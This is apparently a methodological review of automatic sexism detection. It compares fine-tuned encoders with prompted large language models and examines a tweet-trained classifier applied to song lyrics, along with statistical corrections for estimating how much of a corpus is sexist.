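|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.742 | 0.688 | 0.665 |
| Mistral 24B, one question, no training | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.756 |
| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 0.910 | 0.658 | 0.809 |
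| Mistral 24B, checklist | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.863 |

Even without training, the large model ranked unfamiliar texts better than the fine-tuned BERT did. Fine-tuning the large model gave both the best and the worst results in the table, depending on the training data, while the checklist did well every time. But the checklist depends on a capable model. Its average AUC was only 0.569 with the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and rules learned from HateXplain.

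A checklist is also easy to adapt. If a platform changes its policy on quoted abuse, for example, it can relabel some texts and learn new rules from the stored answers. Girón and colleagues tested only hate speech, so a sexism project would need to write its own questions, perhaps one for each category in its codebook.

Edman and colleagues tested transfer to sexism and misogyny directly. They trained their model, HIPPO, on instructions paired with answers, then repeated the training with one test dataset left out each time. The scores are macro F1:

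| Model | EDOS | EVALITA misogyny |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 0.667 | 0.598 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 0.730 | 0.709 |
| HIPPO, trained without this dataset | 0.760 | 0.784 |
| HIPPO, trained on everything | 0.837 | 0.810 |

Training on other datasets closed about half of the gap on EDOS between the prompted Qwen3 and the fully trained HIPPO. It closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap on the EVALITA tweets, but that was an easier test, because the training data still included HatEval, whose organisers had collected and labelled their tweets in a similar way. Training on other datasets made results worse on 6 of the 17 tasks. The prompts left out the datasets' definitions, which probably lowered the scores of the two prompted models.

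### Large language models as labellers and writers

A large language model can label training texts for a smaller model instead of classifying the whole corpus itself. *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy, 2025) compared several models' judgements of EXIST tweets with those of human annotators in six demographic groups. The models predicted the overall verdict to some extent but didn't reproduce the differences between the groups, so they are better suited to producing majority labels than soft labels.

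Language models can also write the training texts. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write short monologues in the voices of 2,285 invented characters, expressing positive or negative views of 34 identity groups. Six automatic judges labelled the texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four labelled it hateful. The researchers then selected 67,452 texts as a balanced training set.

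They first tested the judges on human-labelled posts from HateXplain, leaving out posts labelled offensive but not hateful. All six judges flagged more posts as hateful than the annotators had. The four-vote rule had a recall of 0.92 but a precision of 0.74, so about a quarter of the posts it flagged were not hateful according to the annotators. A classifier trained on such labels will tend to flag too many posts. Anyone using automatic labels should therefore check a few hundred of them by hand.

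DeBERTa trained only on the synthetic texts had an average F1 of 0.775 on four test sets, close to the 0.786 of Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic. But one of the test sets was also written by language models. On the three sets of human-written posts, the averages were 0.737 for DeBERTa, 0.752 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.784 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Existing classifiers also improved mostly on the machine-written test set. Zhang and colleagues took four encoders that already detected hate speech or toxicity and trained them further on the synthetic texts. Average F1 across all four test sets rose by 0.5 to 4.3 points, but on human-written posts alone it changed by between −0.8 and +2.0 points.

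Synthetic data was more useful for new topics. Training with only 540 synthetic texts, which no person had to write or label, raised F1 on a test of emerging hate speech from 0.611 to 0.727 for a RoBERTa classifier and from 0.610 to 0.767 for Llama 3.1 8B. The texts covered subjects such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine.

A small Qwen model detected hate speech against women with an F1 of 0.552 after training on about 2,000 synthetic texts about women, and 0.796 after training on the full set covering all 34 groups. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of groups, but the full set was also 34 times as large. In a separate experiment with DeBERTa, they kept the training set at 2,000 texts, and going from one group to all 34 raised average F1 by less than 2 points. Most of the improvement for women may therefore have come from the additional data.

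### When a small encoder is still worth using

Speed is the clearest advantage of a small encoder. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeBERTa classified 520 texts a second on one graphics processor. At that rate, it would classify a million posts in about half an hour. At the relative speeds they report, Qwen3 32B would need about six hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about two days. The Mistral 24B checklist took 1.24 seconds per text on a less powerful processor, or about two weeks for a million texts.

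Anyone with a saved copy of a small encoder can also reproduce its scores years later, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective. Large models with downloadable weights can be saved too, but they need more expensive hardware.

The main argument against small encoders is that they transfer less well, since an untrained Mistral ranked unseen datasets better than BERT did. Large models can compete even where the encoder has suitable training data. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests on Arabic comments, for example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored slightly higher than the best fine-tuned encoder. Most of the other comparisons use models well behind the strongest of late 2026, so they probably understate what large models can do now.

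Prompting a good large language model with a tested prompt is usually better than fine-tuning when there are only a few thousand texts to classify. For millions of texts, it makes more sense to have the large model label several thousand from the target corpus, correct a sample of those labels by hand, and fine-tune a small encoder on the resulting data.

### Which remedy to try first

The numbers of labels below are rough guides and don't include the test sample.

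| Symptom | Remedy to try first | Target labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Far too many or too few flags, but a good AUC | Reset the threshold | 300 to 500, more if sexism is rare |
| Misses texts with unfamiliar slang or topics | Continue pre-training on target text, then fine-tune again on the source labels | None |
| Flags harmless texts that mention women | Add harmless target texts containing gendered words, and vary any edited examples | A few hundred |
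| Misses kinds of sexism that are rare in the training data | Add datasets that contain them and use the same definition | None |
| Poor AUC, although a classifier trained on the target does well | Fine-tune on target texts, mixing in old ones if the source corpus still matters | At least 500, including 50 or more sexist texts |
| The definition of sexism has changed | Put the new definition in a large model's prompt, or use a checklist | None for a prompt, a few hundred for a checklist |
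| No labelled texts in the target language | Prompt a large model | None, or about five examples |

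## Applying a classifier trained on tweets to song lyrics

Betti and colleagues wanted to measure how common sexism was in English-language songs and how this changed from 1960 to 2009. Earlier studies had relied on people reading the lyrics of small samples of hits. Betti and colleagues instead fine-tuned BERT on the tweets and questionnaire statements that Samory and colleagues had labelled, then ran it on 377,808 songs.

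### Design and results

Because songs are much longer than tweets, the researchers split each song into overlapping groups of four lines (lines 1 to 4, 3 to 6, 5 to 8 and so on). The overlap means that a sentence that runs past the end of one group usually appears whole in the next. A 40-line song has 19 groups. If every song were that long, the corpus would contain about 7.2 million groups.

A song was flagged as sexist if any of its groups scored above 0.725. The classifier flagged 23.7% of all songs, 30.0% of those by male solo artists and 19.6% of those by female solo artists. The share was higher for songs that had appeared in the Billboard charts than for other songs, and it exceeded half for hip hop. It also rose over the decades, especially among male artists and charting songs. These shares have to be corrected for the classifier's errors to estimate how many songs are sexist.

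Betti and colleagues also used a method that doesn't involve the classifier. They trained word embeddings on the lyrics, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. This lets a researcher measure whether a word such as "leader" is closer to male words ("man", "him") or to female ones ("woman", "her"):

association = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

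Songs by male solo artists showed more of these biases, and often stronger ones, than songs by women. In *Tuning Into Bias*, Chen, Satish and colleagues (2024) used the same word lists on 537,553 English songs. Words about strength and intelligence were closer to male words in every genre, while words about weakness tended to be closer to female ones. These results support the idea that lyrics stereotype women, but they can't identify which songs are sexist.

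### How errors add up over a song

A non-sexist song escapes a flag only if the classifier gets every one of its groups right. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of non-sexist groups, and its errors are independent of each other, then:

chance of wrongly flagging the song = 1 − (1 − *f*)^(number of groups)

With a false positive rate of 1% per group, the classifier wrongly flags a 40-line song 17% of the time. For an 80-line song, which has 39 groups, this rises to 32%. Genres with longer lyrics would therefore look more sexist even if they weren't.

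A false-positive rate of about 1% per group is realistic. On the 190 hand-labelled songs, the classifier wrongly flagged 22% of the non-sexist ones. If each of those songs had 40 lines, that would be 1.3% per group.

The formula also gives the difference in length needed to explain the published results. If no song in the corpus were sexist, songs by men would need about 60% more groups than songs by women to produce the gap between 30.0% and 19.6%. If 1% of groups were wrongly flagged, a hip hop song would need about 140 lines to have an even chance of a wrong flag. Few songs are that long, so length alone probably doesn't explain why the classifier flagged most hip hop. But if slang raised the rate to 2% per group, 80 lines would be enough.

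Some of the link between length and sexism is real, because a longer song has more room for a sexist passage. *HULAT_UC3M at MiSonGyny 2025* (Toledo and Segura-Bedmar, 2025) reports a median length of 683 word pieces for misogynistic songs and 337 for the others, in a set of 2,104 Spanish songs labelled by people. Adjusting the results until length made no difference would therefore also remove some real differences in sexism.

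One way around the problem is to report the share of groups flagged as well as the share of songs. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier wrongly flags about 1% of the groups in a non-sexist song, however long the song is. But the share of groups measures how much of the text is sexist rather than how many songs contain something sexist. A researcher who needs the share of songs can measure the false positive rate separately for short and long songs, then use each rate to correct the share for songs of that length.

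### Requiring two or three flagged groups

Betti and colleagues also tried requiring at least two or three flagged groups for a song to count as sexist. Of the songs flagged under the original rule, 25% had one flagged group and 29% had two. Requiring two would reduce the share of songs flagged from 23.7% to about 18%, and requiring three would reduce it to about 11%.

The number of wrong flags a stricter rule removes depends on what causes them. If wrong flags are independent, a non-sexist song will rarely have two. But a single misleading line can affect two groups, because every line except the first two and the last two belongs to two groups. The table compares independent wrong flags with the opposite extreme, in which a misleading line always causes a flag in every group that contains it. In both cases, the classifier wrongly flags 1% of non-sexist groups, and no lines repeat.

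| Flagged groups required | Independent errors, 40 lines | Independent errors, 80 lines | Misleading lines, 40 lines | Misleading lines, 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 32% | 9.6% | 18% |
| Two | 1.5% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 17% |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Requiring two flagged groups to flag a song removes most wrong flags if the classifier's errors on different groups are independent, but hardly any if single lines cause the errors, because one line can get two groups flagged. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between. More than half of the flagged songs had only one or two flagged groups, so a single line could account for the flag on each of those songs.

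Requiring three flagged groups works well in both cases as long as the misleading line occurs only once. If the line is in a chorus that repeats three times, it can produce six flagged groups. Repetition also gives real songs fewer independent chances for error than the formula assumes, because identical groups get identical scores.

Stricter rules also leave comparisons between long and short songs unfair. If errors are independent, the classifier is about twice as likely to wrongly flag an 80-line song as a 40-line song when the rule requires one group, about four times as likely when it requires two, and eight times when it requires three. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 1, so the bias affects the overall totals less. But the stricter rules miss songs with one sexist couplet that the singer never repeats.

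Removing repeated lines before grouping makes the count of flagged groups more meaningful, because a chorus then counts once. Urios Alacreu, Aloy Mayo and Rosso (2025), in *PRHLT-UPV at MiSonGyny 2025*, removed repeated verses, ad-libs and labels such as "[Chorus]" from Spanish lyrics, which cut the median song length from 391 word pieces to 229.

### Why lyrics mislead a classifier

Songs sung in character are hard to judge from a few lines. For example, a song might open with an abusive husband's complaints and end with his wife leaving him. A four-line group from the first verse contains only the husband's words, so the classifier cannot detect that the songwriter condemns him.

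Even with the full lyrics, human annotators and a language model can interpret a character differently. Urios Alacreu and colleagues discuss a song about a game of seduction in which the singer offers to play various parts, including a rapist. The human annotators classified it as violence, but GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, treated the line as role-play and classified it as sexualisation.

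The classifier may wrongly flag ordinary love songs because many repeat "girl", one of the strongest cues for sexism in Samory and colleagues' word-count model. If BERT also relies partly on this word, it would wrongly flag more songs that men sing to women than songs that women sing to men. This error would then account for part of the gap between male and female artists. A researcher could check this by replacing "girl" with "baby" in a few hundred flagged songs and counting how many are no longer flagged.

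Slang and profanity are a bigger concern for comparisons between genres, because they are concentrated in rap. Chen and colleagues used a program to sort songs into topics by vocabulary. The largest topic covers 38% of the rap songs, and its three most typical words are two forms of the n-word and "bitch". The largest topic in pop covers less than 2%. If a classifier treats one of those words as sexist regardless of how the singer uses it, it will repeat the mistake across tens of thousands of songs in one genre. This is more likely because classifiers trained on abusive posts already tend to flag African American English too often.

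Many songs in that topic really are misogynistic, and Chen and colleagues quote lyrics that describe strangling a woman. People also disagree about which uses of the slurs are harmless. A thesis by Huang cites Kleinman and colleagues, who argued in 2009 that women who use "bitch" to empower themselves gain only a "false power" and may reinforce sexism. If so, the classifier is right to flag some lyrics that seem harmless.

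Classifiers can also confuse sexual lyrics with sexist ones. Toro-Jaén, Pachón-Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *I2C-UHU at MiSonGyny 2025*, found that some of the songs their model wrongly flagged were about passion or sex, particularly from a woman's point of view. The songs it missed often used metaphors. In one, the singer regrets not letting a former lover freeze to death. She refers to herself with a feminine adjective, and the quoted lines don't specify the lover's gender, so it isn't obvious that "misogynistic" was the right label.

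*Leveraging LLMs for Topic Modeling and Classification in Brazilian Funk Lyrics* (Yepez Rojas, Santos and colleagues, 2026) also names figurative language and implied meanings as the main difficulties. One response is to measure something less open to interpretation. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Has Music Become Less Misogynistic*, the marketing researcher Jonah Berger and a colleague compared how often women and men are described as competent in a quarter of a million songs, instead of looking for sexist lyrics.

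*Automatic Identification of Misogynistic Content on Social Networks* (2024) describes transfer in the other direction, with phrases from songs added to the training data of misogyny classifiers for social media. The phrases clearly improved results in Spanish, but the English results were only competitive with existing methods. This suggests that tweets and lyrics have something in common, so a classifier trained on tweets is likely to recognise some sexism in songs, even if it misreads much else.

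### Do the trends depend on the threshold?

Betti and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier makes mistakes, but report that the rise over time and the gap between men and women appear at every threshold they tried (0.50, 0.725 and 0.90). Neither finding therefore depends on the choice of 0.725.

Changing the threshold doesn't show whether the classifier makes more mistakes on some kinds of song than on others. Suppose that 10% of songs were sexist in both the 1960s and the 2000s, and that the classifier caught 70% of them in each decade. Suppose its false positive rate also rose from 10% to 30%, because later songs were longer and contained more profanity. The share of songs flagged would then rise from 16% to 34% without any change in sexism. A higher threshold would lower both figures, but the rise could remain, because the classifier may give a song a score as high as 0.99 when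 it misreads a slur.

Labeling songs from each decade and genre would directly test whether the false positive rate differs between them. If the rate is around 22%, measuring it to within 7 percentage points takes about 135 non-sexist songs per group. Comparing five decades would therefore take at least 675 non-sexist songs, about six times the 113 in the existing test set.

There is other evidence that lyrics changed. Chen and colleagues found that the leading topics shifted from romance towards the sexualisation of women. They also cite a 2011 study by Hall and colleagues, in which sexualised content was more than three times as common in songs from 2009 as in songs from 1959. These results make a real increase in sexist lyrics more plausible, but they don't measure its size, because a song can be sexual without being sexist.

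### Labelling lyrics in Spain

In *Evolution over 62 years* (2024), Casanovas-Buliart, Alvarez-Cueva and Castillo trained their classifier on lyrics from the start because they judged the existing social media datasets inadequate for songs. They collected 2,840 of the most popular songs in Spain from 1960 to 2022, mostly in Spanish or English, and divided them into 34,030 paragraphs. One researcher labelled paragraphs and discussed borderline cases with another. They trained three successive versions of the model, using each to choose a varied set of paragraphs to label for the next.

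The final classifier had an F1 of 84% and an AUC of 92% on labelled paragraphs. The article describes the general method, which is to turn each paragraph into a list of numbers and train a classifier on those lists. The model's name appears only in the accompanying code.

The F1 is probably higher than it would be on ordinary paragraphs, because the researchers left a paragraph unlabelled if they had any doubt about it. They did this so that unclear examples wouldn't harm the model's training, but it also kept the hardest cases out of the test. Bazaid and Zubiaga's models made far more errors on comments that annotators disagreed about than on the rest. The Spanish classifier still had to label doubtful paragraphs in the full set of songs.

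Under the rule that one sexist paragraph makes a song sexist, the classifier flagged 51% of the songs. Errors add up here too, because the songs have 12 paragraphs each on average. A false positive rate of just under 6% per paragraph would flag 51% of songs even if none were sexist. Many of the songs surely are sexist, but an F1 score measured on paragraphs is a poor guide to the accuracy of the figure for whole songs. Casanovas-Buliart and colleagues warn that judging a song by one paragraph ignores its context, and they recommend training a classifier on complete songs.

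The Spanish study's 51% isn't comparable with the English study's 23.7%. The Spanish study covers only hits, and its definition of sexism includes hypersexualisation, objectification, controlling or possessive behaviour, and using love to excuse mistreatment. Samory and colleagues' codebook has no separate category for sexualisation, so a classifier trained on their labels may miss much of what the Spanish researchers counted.

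The share of Spanish songs flagged also rose sharply over time. It stayed between 37% and 50% in each five-year period until 2000, then climbed to 77% in the most recent years, with most of the increase after 2015. The researchers had to change sources from a bestseller list to a radio chart and then to Spotify. They note that the increase coincided with streaming overtaking radio, which makes the two hard to separate. Counting the paragraphs per song in each period would at least show whether longer lyrics contributed.

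### Spanish lyrics with one label per song

The largest recent effort to label misogyny in lyrics directly is MiSonGyny, a 2025 competition on Spanish songs. The organisers labelled each song by majority vote, according to ODESIA's *MiSonGyny-2025* (2025). They divided 15 annotators into five teams, each with one man, one woman and one member of the feminist community. *Overview of MiSonGyny at IberLEF 2025*, by Alcántara Medina, Soto Hernandez and colleagues (2025), reports that 15 research teams submitted papers.

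Of the 2,104 training songs, 642 (31%) are misogynistic. Sexualisation is the most common type, with 435 songs, followed by violence with 129 and hate with 78.

The competitors handled long songs in different ways. The table gives macro F1 on the competition's test songs, except in the last row, which is calculated from the share of misogynistic songs in the training set.

| System | How it judges a song | Macro F1 |
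|---|---|---|
| Toledo and Segura-Bedmar | Combines three BERT-style models, one of which accepts 4,096 word pieces | 0.881 |
| Toro-Jaén and colleagues | Gives the lyrics to a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B | 0.836 |
| Urios Alacreu and colleagues, RoBERTa | Removes repetition, then classifies the song as one text | 0.804 |
| Damián-Sandoval and Vázquez-Santana | Learns how much weight to give each group of four lines | 0.803 |
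| Urios Alacreu and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | Uses a prompt with three examples | 0.799 |
| Carmona and colleagues | Takes a majority vote among overlapping passages | 0.788 |
| Organisers' baseline | – | 0.743 |
| Flag no songs | – | 0.41 |

Carmona, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *INFOTEC-NLP at MiSonGyny 2025*, split each song into passages of 100 word pieces and gave every passage the label of the whole song. They trained a Spanish version of BERT on these passages, then flagged a song if the model classified most of its passages as misogynistic. A few misclassified passages therefore won't get a long song flagged, but the method will usually miss a song with one misogynistic verse among ten harmless ones. Such a song also adds errors to the training data, because its harmless verses are labeled misogynistic.

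Damián-Sandoval and Vázquez-Santana (2025), in *DSVS at MiSonGyny 2025*, avoided both problems by training on whole songs instead of separate passages. Their model learns how much weight to give each passage, so one heavily weighted verse can decide the result. In cross-validation, F1 was 0.64 with single lines, 0.75 with groups of four lines and 0.78 with overlapping groups of four. This supports Betti and colleagues' decision to score overlapping groups, but their rule for combining the scores is a problem.

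Prompting came close to fine-tuning even with a small model. On the test songs, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.748 with no examples in the prompt and 0.799 with three. Without examples, it tended to call misogynistic songs harmless. For example, one love song compares a woman to a Barbie, a doll and a princess, and the model described it as affectionate until the prompt included three examples. Newer models would probably do better.

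Toro-Jaén and colleagues also tested their system on 421 labelled songs held out from training. The system wrongly flagged 26 of the 293 non-misogynistic songs (9%) and caught 97 of the 128 misogynistic ones (76%). In the English study, the classifier trained on tweets wrongly flagged 22% of non-sexist songs and caught 69% of sexist ones. The comparison is rough because the languages, labels and definitions differ, but we would expect fewer wrong flags from a system trained on lyrics that classifies each song only once.

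These labels cover only Spanish songs. Someone repeating the English study could fine-tune a multilingual model on them, but to test the model they would still need several hundred labelled English songs from a range of decades and genres.

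## Estimating how much of a corpus is sexist

At the 0.725 threshold, Betti and colleagues' classifier flagged 78 of the 190 hand-labelled songs, and the labels make 77 songs sexist. The totals match because the 25 songs it wrongly flagged almost exactly offset the 24 it missed. That balance depends on the base rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the point at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

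break-even base rate = false positive rate / (false positive rate + share of sexist texts missed)

For the songs, the break-even point is 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.31), or about 42%, close to the 40.5% in the test set. Below that point, the classifier flags more texts than are sexist. If 5% of songs were sexist, it would flag 24% of them all at the same error rates, and if none were, it would still flag 22%. The 23.7% it flagged in the full corpus is therefore a poor estimate of how many songs are sexist.

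### The Rogan and Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and worked out how to adjust it. The flagged texts consist of sexist texts that the classifier caught and non-sexist texts that it wrongly flagged:

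flagged share = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The lyrics classifier had a recall of 0.69 and a false positive rate of 0.22 on the 190 songs, so the estimated share of sexist songs in the whole corpus is (0.237 − 0.22) / (0.69 − 0.22), or about 4%.

This figure is very uncertain. The false positive rate comes from only 113 non-sexist songs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 30%. The base rate would be 17% at the lower end of that interval and effectively 0% at the upper end, where the formula gives a negative number. Lee and colleagues recommend a confidence interval for the base rate that also allows for uncertainty in recall, and it runs from 0% to about 18%.

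The denominator, recall minus false positive rate, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags sexist and non-sexist texts at the same rate. Dividing by the lyrics classifier's *J* of 0.47 roughly doubles any error in the numerator.

The correction can also be very small. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. An automatic detector flagged 26.1% of the skills, close to the share of songs flagged, but correction raised the figure only to 26.5%. The detector had a false positive rate of only 6%, and its wrong flags and misses nearly cancelled out.

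A medical example is closer to the lyrics study. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) corrected the results of a rapid HIV test given to 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa. The test was positive for 5.3% of them, and the corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false positive rate, which they estimated from 32 uninfected people.

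The correction is unreliable when cases are very rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, avoids this problem by applying the correction only to reports selected by an initial search, 78% of which were relevant. The resulting estimate does not cover cases that the search missed.

### Why 4% is not the answer

For female solo artists, the correction gives (0.196 − 0.22) / 0.47, or about −5%. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like this means the error rates don't fit the share of positive results, perhaps because the labelled sample doesn't represent the people or texts being studied. Sampling error could also explain the negative estimate here, since 19.6% is well within the confidence interval for the false positive rate.

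If a classifier flags sexist songs more often than non-sexist ones, its false positive rate can't be higher than the share of all songs it flags. The classifier here flagged only 16.2% of songs by bands with both male and female members. If its error rates were the same for every kind of artist, its false positive rate would be at most 16.2%. With a recall of 0.69, at least 14% of the whole corpus would then be sexist. If there were no false positives, the figure would be 34%.

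The 190 songs may also be unrepresentative of the corpus, because they come from Slim, Parmentier and Piccardi's project *Feminism vs. Sexism in Lyrics: A Portrait of Women in Recent Music*. Recent songs about women probably contain more of the words that mislead the classifier than a typical song from 1960 to 2009. If so, 22% is too high for the corpus and 4% is too low. The available data don't establish how many songs in the corpus are sexist.

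### Trends that appear at every threshold

The gap between male and female solo artists appears at all three of Betti and colleagues' thresholds and also under their stricter rules. When a song needs two flagged groups of lines to count as sexist, 23.1% of men's songs and 14.7% of women's do. When it needs three, the shares are 14.9% and 8.6%.

This is good evidence of a real difference if the error rates are the same for both sexes. As *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows for a classifier used in drug discovery, wrong flags then cancel out when one group's share is subtracted from the other's:

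difference in flagged shares = (recall − false positive rate) × difference in base rates

The flagged gap of 10.4 points would then understate the real one, which would be 10.4 / 0.47, or about 22 points.

The three thresholds provide a way to check this assumption. The real gap can't depend on the threshold, so the correction should give about the same answer each time. The table applies the unrounded error rates of the 190 songs at each threshold:

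| Threshold | All songs | Male solo artists | Female solo artists | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0% | 18.3% | −10.3% | 28.6 |
| 0.725 | 3.3% | 16.9% | −5.4% | 22.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.7% | 8.3% | −2.9% | 11.2 |

The estimated gap falls from 29 points to 11, too large a change to be due to sampling error in the 190 songs. The error rates measured on those songs therefore can't be right for both men's and women's songs. The classifier could still have the same error rates on both groups' songs, but different from the measured ones, in which case men's songs really would be sexist more often.

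But a modest difference in error rates could produce the whole gap. Suppose 10% of songs by each sex are sexist and recall is 0.69 for both. If the false positive rate were 26% for men's songs and 14% for women's, the classifier would flag 30.3% of men's songs and 19.5% of women's, very close to the published 30.0% and 19.6%. In 40-line songs, those false positive rates correspond to wrongly flagging about 1.6% of the four-line groups in men's songs and 0.8% in women's.

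Estimates of change over time have the same problem. In the invented example below, 10% of songs are sexist in both the 1960s and the 2000s, and recall at each threshold is the same as on the 190 songs. Only the share of non-sexist songs containing a slur changes, rising from 5% to 30%.

| Threshold | False positive rate without a slur | False positive rate with a slur | Songs flagged, 1960s | Songs flagged, 2000s |
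|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 70% | 32% | 42% |
| 0.725 | 15% | 60% | 22% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 40% | 11% | 18% |

The flagged share rises at every threshold although sexism hasn't changed. Longer songs would have a similar effect.

Unequal error rates have produced a false result with a more accurate classifier. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) compared Perspective's toxicity labels with human labels on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. After accounting for such mentions, they found that toxic comments got slightly fewer likes when they used Perspective's labels, but found no detectable relationship between toxicity and likes when they used the human labels.

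Using one set of error rates for two groups can reverse a comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, one grader's *J* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, correcting both models' results with shared error rates put the less accurate model clearly ahead. The bias from sharing error rates is proportional to 1/*J*, so it is largest for weak classifiers.

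Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each group before using shared error rates. For the lyrics, that means labelling random samples of songs by men and by women, and from different decades. These samples also allow the use of better methods than the Rogan and Gladen correction.

### Combining the classifier with a random sample

Suppose a classifier flags 24% of 100,000 songs, and people label 1,000 songs drawn at random from the same corpus. The figures are invented:

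| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sexist | 73 | 31 | 104 |
| Labelled non-sexist | 177 | 719 | 896 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The simplest estimate of the base rate uses only the labellers' decisions. The labellers found 104 sexist songs in 1,000, or 10.4%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points (all margins here are for 95% confidence).

Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the classifier's average error in the sample from the share of the whole corpus it flagged. In the sample, the classifier flagged 25.0% of songs and 10.4% were sexist, so it overestimated by 14.6 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 24.0% flagged in the whole corpus gives an estimate of 9.4%.

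To find the margin, count each wrong flag as +1, each miss as −1 and each correct decision as 0. Here that means 177 values of +1, 31 of −1 and 792 of 0, with a variance of 0.187. The corpus is so large that its flagged share adds almost no uncertainty, so:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.187 / 1,000) = 0.027

That is 2.7 points, worse than the 1.9 points from ignoring the classifier. *PPI++* (2023) points out that this can happen when predictions are inaccurate, and fixes it by giving the classifier a weight *w*:

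estimate = sexist share of sample + *w* × (flagged share of corpus − flagged share of sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the classifier, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The method uses the weight that gives the smallest margin. Here that weight is about 0.25, so the estimate is 10.4% + 0.25 × (24.0% − 25.0%), or 10.1%.

The same number is easier to calculate when the classifier outputs only yes or no. In the sample, 29.2% of the flagged songs and 4.1% of the others were sexist. Applying those rates to the corpus, where 24% of songs were flagged, gives 0.24 × 0.292 + 0.76 × 0.041 = 0.101.

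The same 1,000 labels therefore give four different estimates:

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen correction | 8.4% | ±5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.4% | ±2.7 points |
| Labels alone | 10.4% | ±1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 10.1% | ±1.8 points |

The Rogan and Gladen correction does worst because it uses the labels only to measure the classifier's error rates and ignores how many of the sampled songs were sexist. Ignoring that number helps when sexist texts make up a different share of the labelled texts than of the corpus. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays accurate in that case, while the alternatives they examined can become biased. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a version of the correction to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images. But the classifier's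 error rates must still be the same in the labelled texts and the corpus, and nobody has shown that they are for the songs.

### How many labels a given margin needs

In the worked example, the classifier saves little labelling because most of its flags are wrong. A more accurate one would save much more. The table shows how many randomly sampled texts need labels when 10% of a large corpus is sexist. The last two columns use the PPI++ method.

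| Margin of error | Labels alone | Recall 0.70, false positive rate 20% | Recall 0.85, false positive rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 380 | 340 | 130 |
| ±2 points | 860 | 760 | 280 |
| ±1 point | 3,460 | 3,040 | 1,140 |

The number of labels saved in real projects also varies. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, but 764 instead of 900 for a question about gene expression.

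Taking more of the labelled sample from flagged texts also reduces the number of labels needed. With the weaker classifier in the table, a random sample would be 25% flagged texts and would need about 760 labels to reach a margin of 2 points. Raising the flagged share to 43% could reduce that to about 650. The calculation then has to treat flagged and unflagged texts separately, as in the easier method above.

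For the lyrics study, a random sample would require far less labelling than a larger test set from elsewhere. If 4% of the songs are sexist, labelling about 370 random songs would estimate that share to within 2 percentage points without using the classifier. To reach the same margin with the Rogan and Gladen correction, the test set would need about 7,000 non-sexist songs instead of 113.

Comparing groups takes more labels. If about 10% of songs are sexist, measuring the gap between men's and women's songs to within 3 percentage points takes about 770 labelled songs from each group. 140 songs from each would be plenty to detect a gap as large as 22 points.

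### Comparing many groups and years

A researcher who wants to study artist gender, genre and year together would need a separate sample for every combination. Regression avoids this by estimating the effect of each factor from all the songs at once, but the classifier's errors can still distort the result.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) present in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, corrects for this by giving every text an adjusted label. A model first predicts the chance that each text is sexist, using the classifier's output and facts such as genre. For texts that nobody has labelled, the adjusted label is this prediction. For the others it is:

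adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being chosen for labelling

Suppose the prediction for a certain kind of song is 0.3 and each song has a 5% chance of being chosen for a person to label. If the person labels a chosen song sexist, its adjusted label is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.05, or 14.3. If the person labels it non-sexist, its adjusted label is 0.3 − 0.3 / 0.05, or −5.7. Songs that aren't chosen keep the predicted 0.3. The values 14.3 and −5.7 make no sense for individual songs, but the average across all the songs, chosen or not, is right even when the prediction is wrong. If only 10% of such songs are sexist, the adjusted labels will average 0.1, not 0.3.

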